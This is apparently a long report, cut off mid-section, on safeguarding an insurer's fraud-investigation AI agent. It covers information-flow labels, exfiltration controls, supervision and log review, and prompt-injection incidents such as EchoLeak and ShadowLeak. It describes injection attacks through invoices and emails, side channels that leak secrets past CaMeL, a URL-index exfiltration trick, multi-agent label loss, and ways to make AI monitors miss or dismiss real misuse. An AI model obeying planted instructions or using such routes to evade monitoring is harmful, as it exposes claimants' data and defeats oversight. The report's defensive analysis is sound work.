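Suppose the insurer's committee has amended the authorisation to let the agent write to clinics, and an investigator asks it to query two of clinic 118's bills.

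| Step | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator asks the agent to write to clinic 118 | Yes | Fraud team, clinic 118 |
| The agent opens clinic 118's two invoices | No, the clinic wrote them | Fraud team, clinic 118 |
| The agent opens an invoice from clinic 204 for comparison | No | Fraud team, clinic 204 |
| The context now combines all of these | No | Fraud team |
| The agent tries to email its letter to clinic 118 | Refused under both policies | |

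The task's grant allows the email, so an ordinary permission check would let it through. The labels block it because the letter may contain details from clinic 204's invoice. Such a leak can happen without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a similar example, in which an agent answering a user's email is about to send one colleague's confidential sales figures to another.

The insurer could add a deletion date to each label and give combined data the earliest deletion date among its sources. A summary of three invoices would then expire when the first invoice does.

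### How CaMeL and FIDES let more work through

This simple version is too strict, because the agent could never write to a clinic after reading one of its invoices. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES (by Costa and colleagues), reduce the problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. Both build on the developer Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work and calls tools, and only a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text.

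In FIDES, the privileged model receives a placeholder, such as "invoice 1", whenever the real text would make its context less trusted. The quarantined model reads clinic 118's invoices and drafts the letter, which FIDES stores behind another placeholder with its own labels. The privileged model then sends that placeholder's contents to the clinic. The insurer can set a finer policy that requires the decision to send and the recipient, but not the message, to come from trusted data. Under this policy, the software allows the letter but would still block a draft that used clinic 204's invoice.

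CaMeL goes further by having the privileged model write the whole plan as a short program before it sees any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that text in an invoice can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new step. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, instead of using one label for the whole context. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across queries, also describes this difference.

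Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Without policies, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent. With policies on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or the one using FIDES. The placeholders let the agent finish more of its legitimate work, as these completion rates without attacks show.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
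|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the policies cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovers only 8 points of that loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gain was 16 points. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with placeholders, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the policies forbid.

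### Tasks that the labels rule out

Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of these by design, because an outsider's text would have determined where money went. The insurer's agent would similarly be unable to follow instructions in a claimant's letter.

FIDES partially solves this problem. The quarantined model can return a single yes or no, and a policy may let the agent act on it, since one word leaves little room for a planted instruction. This is poor protection for a fraud inquiry. The insurer needs to know whether two bills are for separate sessions, and a dishonest clinic only has to change the answer from "no" to "yes". Labels limit what the agent does with an invoice, but they can't ensure that the invoice is accurate or that the quarantined model reads it correctly.

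Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose even more of their ability to complete tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by requiring a single plan, with loops and branches, before the agent looks at the screen. *Secure-CUA* (2026) compared designs on 400 web tasks. A CaMeL-style agent completed 13.17% of them, while an unprotected agent completed 55.12%. Secure-CUA's own design, which commits to a new short plan at each step, completed 53.55%. An agent exploring unfamiliar tables also has to adjust as it goes, so planning one step at a time would probably suit the insurer better than planning everything in advance.

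### Where the tracking can fail

The guarantee holds only where the software follows the data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two gaps in CaMeL. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the secret causes the program to skip that step. An attacker can therefore arrange for an unchanged, unmarked variable to reveal the secret. CaMeL also retries after its policy blocks an attempt, and it does so outside the part of the system that tracks data. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret through whether it was blocked, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

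Garby and colleagues built a replacement with machine-checked proofs that its labels track every information flow within their model. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with CaMeL's policies turned off. Turning those policies on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands data to another. Peters-Gill et al. protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The first two agents treated an instruction planted in the database as data and did not follow it. But the second agent then put the summary, which carried the planted instruction, into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

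The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer legitimate tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. A partner's agent should therefore receive claimants' data only if it also accepts the labels.

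### When everything becomes sensitive

Strict labels spread because once an agent has read one sensitive record, everything it produces afterwards counts as sensitive. This problem is known as label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents working through tasks of 20 tool calls. Labels spread further when agents communicated through a central coordinator than when they communicated directly, because the coordinator picked up every label. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement eliminated it. The simulations used no real models, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

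The insurer could apply this by letting one agent read invoices and another handle table names and totals. Beyond that, someone or something has to remove labels safely, and recent designs differ in how they limit the damage:

- *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. None of 34 attack calls got past its integrity policy, but a wrong estimate could remove a label that mattered.
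- *APPA* (2026) keeps every label and, when a policy blocks a step, searches for a permitted route to the same result.
- *Flowsh* (2026) adds labels to the command line that an agent uses. Completed tasks took 25% to 34% longer and used 24% to 55% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.
- FlowSeal, from Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, checks every write and share outside the agent's model. It held leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of protected items while completing 72.4% of ordinary tasks, against 75.9% for the best alternative.

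FlowSeal also addresses leaks in which the agent writes nothing sensitive. In one of Shim and colleagues' attacks, an outsider asks the agent to tidy a page that mixes true and invented facts about someone, and the agent reveals which facts are true by refusing to delete them. However, FlowSeal uses a separate model to decide whether an output reveals a protected record, and that model can be wrong.

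Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. But the insurer should not copy Microsoft's example settings. The code-hosting service GitHub labels files from private repositories as both private and trusted. The insurer's archive is also private, but it should not be labelled trusted because clinics and claimants wrote much of it. One sample policy also lets an agent send a message to people who aren't allowed to read its contents if the request came from a trusted context. This stops planted instructions but not an employee who asks the agent to send out a former partner's claims, so the insurer should always require both a trusted context and recipients who are allowed to read the message.

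### Closing the ways out

Labels govern only the tool calls that the software checks. The network should block every other route out, in case the agent runs a script or the runtime has a flaw. The insurer's runtime needs to reach the enforcement point, the model's provider and the fraud team's case system. A firewall can block all other destinations, as well as lookups of unknown domain names, since data can be sent out inside the name being looked up.

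An agent that needs web access is harder to contain. A web address can carry private data to the site's owner, as the image links in OpenAI's log viewer could. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the user may not notice this, because an agent can load an address in the background.

A list of trusted sites doesn't solve this. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted address can lead to an attacker's site. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings.

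Before an agent automatically loads a web address, OpenAI checks whether that exact address is in an index of public pages, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address was already public, it is unlikely to contain a particular user's data, so the agent may load it. Otherwise, the agent has to look for another site or the user sees a warning.

OpenAI presents the check as one layer of defence and says it doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy. The check may also not stop every leak through web addresses. In principle, an attacker could publish 26 pages, one for each letter, wait for the index to include them, and have an agent open them in the order that spells a claimant's name. This is another reason to deny web access to an agent that reads medical claims. The agent's answers, like its log, should appear as plain text, without working links or images.

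Some records still have to be sent out. If the committee allows the fraud team to send 38 pairs of invoices to the insurer's lawyer, the agent can prepare the file in a holding area that it can't send from. An employee outside the fraud team then decides whether to approve the file after seeing the recipient, the number of claimants, the types of data and the label that blocked automatic sending. The software should request approval only when a file would reach someone who isn't already allowed to read its contents, so that requests are rare enough for people to read closely.

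The approval should apply to one exact file. The software records the file's hash when the employee approves it and computes the hash again before sending. If the agent has added a 39th pair after approval, the hashes differ and the software doesn't send the file.

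## Reviewing the agent's searches afterwards

The employee who approves the lawyer's file sees 38 pairs of invoices, but not the other records the agent read to find them. Somebody has to review the log to learn whether the whole search was proper. The European Court of Human Rights required both supervision and after-the-fact review. A supervisor looks for problems that nobody has reported, while a reviewer usually acts on a complaint and can order a remedy.

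### How Britain and Sweden checked their services

In Britain the supervisor was the Interception of Communications Commissioner, who had to have held high judicial office. In 2016 the commissioner's inspectors visited all nine agencies that intercepted communications. They examined 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year (paragraphs 407 to 410 of the UK judgment). They worked in three steps:

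1. They selected warrants across different types of crime and threat, concentrating on the most sensitive or interesting.
2. They spent several days reading the documents before each inspection, including the analysts' reasons for each selector. Each reason had to stand on its own.
3. They picked out whatever needed explaining and interviewed the staff involved.

The law required officials to hand over any document the commissioner needed. After each inspection, the agency received formal recommendations and had two months to report its progress. Because one warrant could cover many selectors, inspectors saw a much smaller share of searches than of warrants.

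Complaints went to a separate body, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, led by a High Court judge. Anyone who believed they were under secret surveillance could apply, even if nobody had notified them (paragraph 413). The tribunal could read secret documents, ask a lawyer to argue for complainants who could not attend a closed hearing, award compensation, cancel a warrant and order the destruction of records.

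The tribunal's hearings could also lead the government to disclose secret rules. When ten human rights organisations complained after Snowden's leaks, the government would neither confirm nor deny intercepting their messages, so the tribunal decided the legal questions on assumed facts. After a closed hearing, the government disclosed some of its internal rules on foreign intelligence, and it later added a chapter on the subject to its public code of practice (paragraphs 20 and 29 to 36).

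In Sweden one body, the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate, did both jobs. The European Court of Human Rights noted that from 2009 to 2017 the Inspectorate inspected the FRA, the signals agency, 102 times and sent it 15 opinions (paragraph 53 of the Swedish judgment). The Inspectorate could stop an operation or have the results destroyed, but never found a reason to do so. It also handled 132 requests from people asking it to check whether the FRA had intercepted their communications lawfully, and found nothing unlawful (paragraph 61).

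Outsiders could not easily tell whether the FRA had behaved well or the inspectorate had missed things, because complainants learned only that an investigation had taken place. Sweden's National Audit Office criticised the inspectorate in 2015 for documenting its inspections poorly and setting no clear goals. The country's data protection authority criticised the FRA in 2010 and 2016 for not properly monitoring the logs that could reveal misuse of personal data.

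The inspectorate also gave the FRA access to cables and checked its selectors, so a complaint might call the inspectorate's own work into question. The court saw a "temptation to overlook an omission or misconduct" in this arrangement (paragraph 359).

### Who should supervise and who should decide

The insurer should keep both jobs separate from the committee that approved the agent. The arrangement below is a suggestion.

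| | Supervisor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| At the insurer | The data protection officer, with trained staff to read the log | An outside lawyer or retired judge on a fixed term |
| At a tax authority | An independent commissioner | A court or tribunal |
| When they act | Every week while the agent is in use | After a complaint, or when the supervisor refers a case |
| Main power | To suspend a case immediately | To make binding orders |
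| Who receives their reasons | The committee and the board | The complainant, and the public in anonymised form |

The data protection officer is a weak check on management because the officer works for the insurer. The insurer also chooses and pays the reviewer, and could decline to renew the contract of one who often rules against it. Claimants therefore need a remedy that depends on neither, and the GDPR lets them complain to the national data protection authority or go to court.

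### The six steps of a review

Suppose the supervisor picks a query from case 431 in which the agent opened 11 invoices belonging to one claimant. The review could go as follows:

1. *Draw the sample.* Software that the fraud team does not control chooses queries from the log. The team does not know in advance which ones.
2. *Reconstruct the task.* The supervisor reads the investigator's question, the agent's earlier queries and the records that the model received. In this case the agent had found two matching bills from March, then opened every physiotherapy invoice the claimant had sent that year.
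3. *Test purpose and proportionality.* The search served the approved purpose, since it concerned a possible duplicate bill. But the two March invoices would have been enough, and the other nine showed the course of the claimant's treatment over a year.
4. *Decide.* The supervisor finds that opening the two invoices was proper and opening the other nine was not. If the log had lacked a necessary entry, the finding would be "undecidable", and the insurer would have to fix the logging.
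5. *Remedy.* The insurer deletes the agent's copies of the nine invoices, and the committee changes the rule so that the agent can open only the invoices behind a matching pair.
6. *Report.* The supervisor records the finding and its reasons, and checks two months later that the new rule works.

The supervisor can settle a case like this one. The reviewer should decide the case instead when an employee may have misused the agent, a claimant may have suffered harm, or the fraud team disputes the finding.

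### How many queries to read

The agent makes about 150,000 queries a month. Suppose that 30 of them are improper. If the supervisor reads a random share p of the queries, the chance of finding at least one improper query is

1 − (1 − p)³⁰.

With a 1% sample, or 1,500 queries, the chance is about 26%. To raise it to 95%, the supervisor has to read about 9.5%, or 14,250 queries. At two minutes each, that takes 475 hours a month, which is full-time work for about three people.

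A clean sample is also weak evidence that the agent made no improper queries. Even if it made nearly 300 in the month, a 1% sample would miss all of them one time in 20.

The supervisor can improve the odds of finding an improper query by reading a larger share of the riskier ones. Under the shares assumed for the three tiers, the supervisor could read all 300 of a month's protected queries, 10% of the 2,700 person-linked queries that a person checked, 2% of the 27,000 that the fixed rule allowed and 0.3% of the 120,000 routine ones, for a total of 1,470. If a person had approved half of the 30 improper queries and the rule had allowed the other half, the chance of finding at least one would be 85%. But the chance would fall to about 9% if all 30 were routine queries.

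Sampling single queries works better than sampling whole cases. Suppose the month's queries belong to 500 cases of equal size, and one employee made all 30 improper queries in a single case. If a supervisor read five whole cases chosen at random, there would be a 1% chance of including that case. A random sample of the same number of queries would have a 26% chance of including at least one of the 30, and the supervisor could then open the rest of the case.

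Screening software can check every query and pass the suspicious ones to a person. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI monitors, uses two measures for such software. The miss rate is the share of actual misbehaviour that a monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. A tool with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1% would produce these results at the insurer:

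| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper queries | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Proper queries | 1,500 | 148,470 | 149,970 |
| All queries | 1,527 | 148,473 | 150,000 |

Only about one alert in 57 flags an improper query, because proper queries are much more common. Reading the alerts is still far more efficient than random sampling. It takes 51 hours, about as long as reading a 1% sample, which would contain 0.3 improper queries on average.

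The supervisor should still read a small random sample of searches, because a tool may miss a type of misuse that its designers did not expect. To measure the miss rate, the supervisor can add improper searches for invented claimants to the log and count how many the tool flags. Neither method can find searches that left no log entry, such as those made with the FBI's filter tool.

### Explaining each access from other records

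Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, developed a way to screen access logs at the University of Michigan Health System. In one week, about 12,000 staff accessed the records of 124,000 patients some 4.5 million times. Hospitals tend to give staff wide access and look for misuse later, partly because staff change departments often and a wrongly refused request could harm a patient.

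The method relies on most proper accesses having a reason recorded elsewhere in the database. If a doctor opened Alice's record, the appointments table may show that Alice had an appointment with that doctor. Fabbri and LeFevre call a general reason of this kind an explanation template, which is a database query that looks for a path from the patient, through other tables, to the employee who opened the record. An appointment with a different doctor explains the access only if something links the two doctors, such as working in the same department. A person reviews any access that has no explanation.

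Simple templates explained 90% of all accesses, but mostly because the same employee had opened the same record before. Among first accesses, a direct link to the doctor through an appointment, visit or document explained about 11%. The database recorded which doctor a patient was seeing but not which nurses worked with that doctor.

To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre used the log itself to group staff who opened the same patients' records. One group consisted largely of cancer centre staff, and another of people working in psychiatric care. With these groups added, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses on the day used for testing. Software could also discover templates automatically. The shortest ones explained 34% of first accesses, and longer ones that used the groups explained 73%.

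Fabbri and LeFevre tested whether the templates would also explain improper accesses by adding fake ones that paired employees and patients at random. With broad working groups, more than 90% of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. Random pairings are easier to detect than an actual snoop, who may look up a neighbour being treated on the ward where the snoop works. Counting earlier access as a reason is also risky, because one improper access would make every later one seem justified. If 6% of a week's accesses had no explanation, the hospital would still have about 270,000 to investigate.

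The method should suit the insurer's fraud team better than a hospital, because the team's agent does one narrow job. A template could trace a path from the claimant to two matching bills, then to the clinic, the case and the investigator assigned to it. The fixed rule already looks for matching bills before the agent opens an invoice, so the later check should also use other evidence, such as who assigned the case. Otherwise, neither check would catch a mistake in the rule.

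### Unusual behaviour is not misconduct

Other tools look for suspicious patterns, using either fixed rules or software that learns what is normal. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) compared the two on 500 simulated sessions of staff accessing health records, 99 of them suspicious. The rules used details such as the hour and whether the user worked for the provider that held the record. They flagged all 99, and about 85% of their alerts were correct. Isolation Forest, a standard learning method, raised fewer alerts but missed some of the suspicious sessions.

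Those results would look much worse at the insurer, because a fifth of Hoang's sessions were suspicious and improper queries are far rarer at the insurer. The rules wrongly flagged roughly 4% of the normal sessions. At that rate, the insurer would get about 6,000 false alarms a month, compared with 30 improper queries. Tests on real logs are also rare, according to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*.

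A high score may also reflect who the employee is more than the search itself. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) studied language models that score how unusual an employee's activity is each day. The data came from a simulated company whose records included job and personality details. Scores that covered those details ranked an insider's day of misuse above one of that person's normal days 68% of the time, compared with 85% for scores that covered only what the person did.

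The supervisor should check whether a query fits the task it was run for, not whether the investigator is unusual. An investigator who works at night or handles rare treatments will stand out without having done anything wrong.

### AI models as reviewers

A language model can read every log entry, but recent tests show high error rates. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on recorded runs of agents doing office tasks. When the model checked every action, it flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones. When fixed rules chose the actions for it to check, it flagged 72.8% of the unsafe runs and 5.9% of the safe ones, and used 69% fewer tokens.

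If the insurer's investigators ask 15,000 questions a month, a false alarm rate of 5.9% means about 885 wrong flags. The rate is uncertain, because the same set-up wrongly flagged 24.2% of the safe runs in a smaller validation set. The model also judged each action without access to what came next, so a reviewer with the complete log might do better. Some misses came from poor logging. The log recorded only the number of the page element for a browser click, so the rules could not check what the agent had clicked.

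Confidentiality seems especially hard to judge. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with memory, tested an AI judge on 417 medical cases. The judge found every violation, but a third of its flags were wrong. Across all the study's cases, confidentiality caused the most false alarms, partly because the judge was too strict and partly because it reported leaks that had not happened.

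A single accuracy score can hide such differences between models. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on the simulated logs of a company where three employees posed a threat. Eight of the models had the same F1 score, 0.80, for picking out suspicious activity. F1 combines the share of misuse found with the share of flags that are correct. But even models whose final verdicts were equally accurate differed roughly a hundredfold in the false alarms they raised while picking out suspicious activity.

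In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker tricks an employee by phone and then logs in as that employee. The weaker models detected the attack but blamed the employee, whom the stronger models recognised as a victim. The insurer should therefore hear from the person named in the log before punishing anyone.

An AI reviewer can also repeat what the agent says about itself. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents, put a fault into one step, and asked another model to find it. In one set of trials, when no agent had named the faulty step, the reviewing model found it 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports and 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Deleting the line in which each agent named the step it suspected raised accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2%. When an agent had named the faulty step, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to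 55.7%.

False accusations spread in the same way. When an agent raised a false alarm, the reviewing model blamed an innocent party in 34.4% or 62.6% of cases, depending on which model the agents used. The insurer's AI reviewer should first reach a finding from the queries, the bills and the records the agent received. It can then read the agent's explanation and note whether that changes the finding.

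### What a model may dismiss

The insurer could also use a model to cut down the 1,527 alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this on security alerts in a simulated company modelled on Google. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks. Attackers could raise that share by writing innocent explanations into fields they controlled.

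At the same rates, the insurer's staff would have about 150 false alarms and 15 to 19 improper queries left to read. This would take them under six hours instead of 51, but the model would have wrongly dismissed 8 to 12 of the 27 improper queries. If staff read a tenth of the dismissed alerts, about 136, they would have a 57% to 72% chance of finding at least one of those mistakes.

Canale got better results by fixing in advance which alerts the model could dismiss. High-risk alerts went straight to a person. In the first three simulated companies, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge, though it dismissed four attacks in three further companies. The insurer could let a model dismiss alerts about totals and table names, but not alerts about protected people, complaints or any search that involves a claimant's diagnosis. For those, the model would only suggest which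 to read first.

### Stopping a search and undoing its effects

A supervisor who suspects misuse should be able to suspend a case, an employee's access or the whole agent before the investigation ends. Waiting for proof could let the agent read thousands more records, while a few days' pause in a search for duplicate bills does little harm. The reviewer should confirm or lift the suspension within a fixed time, such as five working days, so that the fraud team has someone to appeal to.

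If a search was improper, the insurer has to delete the copied records and anything that resulted from the search, which may include a clinic's name on the fraud list, a lesson in the agent's memory and a file already sent to a lawyer. The trace number in the log helps the supervisor find these results. But deleting everything immediately would destroy the evidence that a claimant needs for a complaint, so the reviewer should keep a sealed copy until the matter is closed.

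An investigator who has read a former partner's medical history may still remember it after the results are deleted, so the reviewer needs to be able to award compensation, as Britain's tribunal could. If the insurer has already acted on the results, for instance by withholding a payment, it should reverse that decision and reconsider it without the improper evidence.

### Telling the people affected

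Swedish law required the FRA to notify a person whose name or other personal identifier it had used as a selector, normally within a month of the end of the mission. But secrecy could delay the notice, and the duty lapsed after a year. The FRA never sent such a notice (paragraphs 58 to 60 and 354 of the Swedish judgment). A committee made up mainly of members of parliament concluded that the duty did nothing to protect privacy (paragraph 80).

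An insurer has much less to keep secret, so it should tell claimants about any improper search of their records, including what the agent read, who was responsible and what the insurer has done about it. The GDPR already requires some of this. It generally treats an employee looking up a claimant without authority as a data breach. The insurer must report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the claimant if the risk is high.

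For proper searches, the insurer could add an entry to the claimant's online account instead of sending a letter. The entry might read, "On 14 September our fraud team's AI agent opened two of your physiotherapy invoices to check whether a clinic had billed twice." Fabbri and LeFevre designed their explanations partly so that patients could see why each person had opened their record and report anything suspicious.

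An entry that appears during an inquiry could warn the clinic, so the insurer may need to withhold it until the case closes. The delay needs a firm limit, such as 90 days, or the exception could become the norm, as it did in Sweden. Only the outside reviewer should be able to extend the delay.

### Complaints that do not depend on notice

The supervisor will miss some improper searches, and the insurer will not notify claimants about those. Any claimant should therefore be able to ask the reviewer whether the agent has read their records and, if so, whether it had good reason to. The claimant should not have to offer evidence, because only the insurer has the log.

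The reviewer searches the log for the claimant's number, reconstructs each task and hears both sides. The decision should state which records the agent read, when and for what purpose, and explain why the search was proper or improper. If an inquiry is still open, the reviewer can send a short reply first and the full reasons when the case closes. If the material is secret, another option is to give the reasons to a security-cleared lawyer, as the European Court of Human Rights suggested in the Swedish case (paragraph 361).

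The deadline for complaints has to fall before the insurer erases the log details needed to answer them. If the insurer erases claimants' details six months after a case closes, a claimant who complains in the seventh month can't get a reasoned answer. The account entry should therefore appear as soon as the case closes and give the deadline, and the insurer should not erase any log entries that a complaint concerns while the complaint is open.

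## Testing the safeguards against planted instructions and stolen access

A claimant can get compensation through a complaint, but only after somebody has misused the records. Attacks on other companies' AI tools since 2025 show where outsiders get in and what they take, so they are a useful test of how much misuse the insurer's safeguards would prevent.

### EchoLeak and other attacks by email

In 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing an employee who used it, even if the employee didn't click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, describes it as the first such exploit in a working AI product. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Copilot retrieved company data from outside the email and put it into a request that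 the attacker could observe. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

Christodorescu and colleagues include a data theft through Copilot among their 11 case studies. They attribute the theft to three failures: the assistant had more access than it needed, the system did not check every access, and nothing controlled where the data went.

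A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. One email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to an outsider. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. A firewall around the runtime therefore helps the insurer only if the runtime is on the insurer's own network. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has to block the routes by which data could leave and supply the log.

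In January 2026 the security company Radware disclosed ZombieAgent, a flaw in ChatGPT's connections to other services and its saved memory. It let an attacker steal data, take over accounts and keep that access. OpenAI had patched it in December 2025. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* states that thefts had already occurred, but the summary is AI-generated and names no victims. Researchers found all three flaws, so the cases show that such thefts are possible but not that they are common.

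### How often planted instructions succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models with planted instructions. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least once. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of 19 models, many of them small or older, found an average attack success rate of 19.6%. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which includes success rates for repeated attempts.

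| Test | Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 8.5% |
| *INFUSE* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 8.4% |
| *INFUSE* | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 1 | 41.9% |
| System card | Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding tasks, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| System card | Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
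| System card | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| System card | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every attempt in one setting and failed most of the time in another. Even a failed attack can disrupt the agent's work. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lower attack success rates in *INFUSE*, but its task score fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained planted instructions.

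A clinic that sends the insurer hundreds of invoices a year can try hundreds of times, so the rate for one attempt is misleading. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had the same independent chance, the last figure would be

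1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The lower measured figure suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and that repeated attempts help the attacker less on the harder ones. The insurer therefore can't calculate its long-run risk from a single-attempt rate.

Newer models released since then probably resist attacks better. The contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows that the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes further rounds of Gray Swan's competition up to August 2026 and a new bounty for attacks on agents already in commercial use. The insurer should look for results for the model it uses, on a similar task and with many attempts allowed, but still plan for some attacks to succeed.

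### From a line in an invoice to the harm

Suppose clinic 118 plants an instruction in an invoice, and the insurer's agent follows it. The clinic might instruct the agent to send other claimants' invoices to an outside address, or to treat all the clinic's double bills as genuine. The safeguards work much better against the first instruction than the second.

| Safeguard | Sending records out | Clearing the clinic's bills |
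|---|---|---|
| The committee's authorisation | Nothing by itself | Nothing |
| Task-scoped grant and mandatory rules | Limits the agent to 40,000 claimants' physiotherapy records, without diagnoses | Nothing |
| A reason written by the agent | Nothing | Nothing |
| The fixed rule on matching bills, with a person for exceptions | Limits which invoices the agent can open | Nothing |
| Limit on people per case | Limits the total to 3,300 claimants | Nothing |
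| Information-flow labels | Prevents the sending, if the software tracks the data correctly | Nothing |
| Network limits and plain-text answers | Prevents the sending by other routes | Nothing |
| Rules on saved memory | Limits the effect to one case | Limits the effect to one case |
| Log and supervision | Detects the refused requests | Detects it only if somebody rereads the invoices |

The agent can clear the clinic's bills just by giving the investigator a wrong answer, without using forbidden data or an outside address. The insurer can catch this by comparing clinics. If the agent confirms duplicates for 400 of the 3,000 claimants with suspicious pairs, the average rate is 13.3%. A clinic with 60 suspicious pairs and an average rate would have all of them cleared only about once in 5,400 times (0.867⁶⁰). Duplicate rates differ between clinics, so a clean result doesn't prove that the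 clinic planted anything, but an employee should reread those 60 pairs without the agent's help.

### Why approvals and written reasons do little

The European Court of Human Rights' rules on justifying strong selectors depend on the analyst knowing whose orders to follow. An analyst who invents a reason knows it is false and risks being caught. But an agent that follows a planted instruction treats it as part of the task, so it can produce a plausible reason without sign of deceit, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. The committee's approval doesn't prevent this either, because the instruction reaches an agent the committee has already approved.

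Christodorescu and colleagues point out that useful agents have to adjust to what they read, so the insurer can't solve the problem by having its agent ignore everything in a document that affects its work. An agent asked to summarise a software problem, for example, may find that the problem depends on another and sensibly summarise both. Whether such a change is legitimate depends on who wrote the text that prompted it and how far it alters the task. A web browser usually loads a script from a known address, but an agent has no equally dependable way to tell where an instruction came from.

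A legitimate invoice may carry a note that it corrects an earlier invoice, which gives the agent a good reason to open the earlier one. A dishonest clinic can write the same note about a different patient's invoice. The agent would record the same reason in both cases, so an approver who saw only that reason would have no grounds to refuse the second request.

Narrow grants and outbound limits are more dependable because neither depends on detecting whether a planted instruction has misled the agent. Outbound limits protect best against theft, since the clinic gains nothing from records that never leave the insurer. But if even one outbound route is overlooked, records can still get out, and the narrow grant then limits the loss to 40,000 claimants' records instead of all 2,000,000.

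### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and Drift held the tokens for those connections. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

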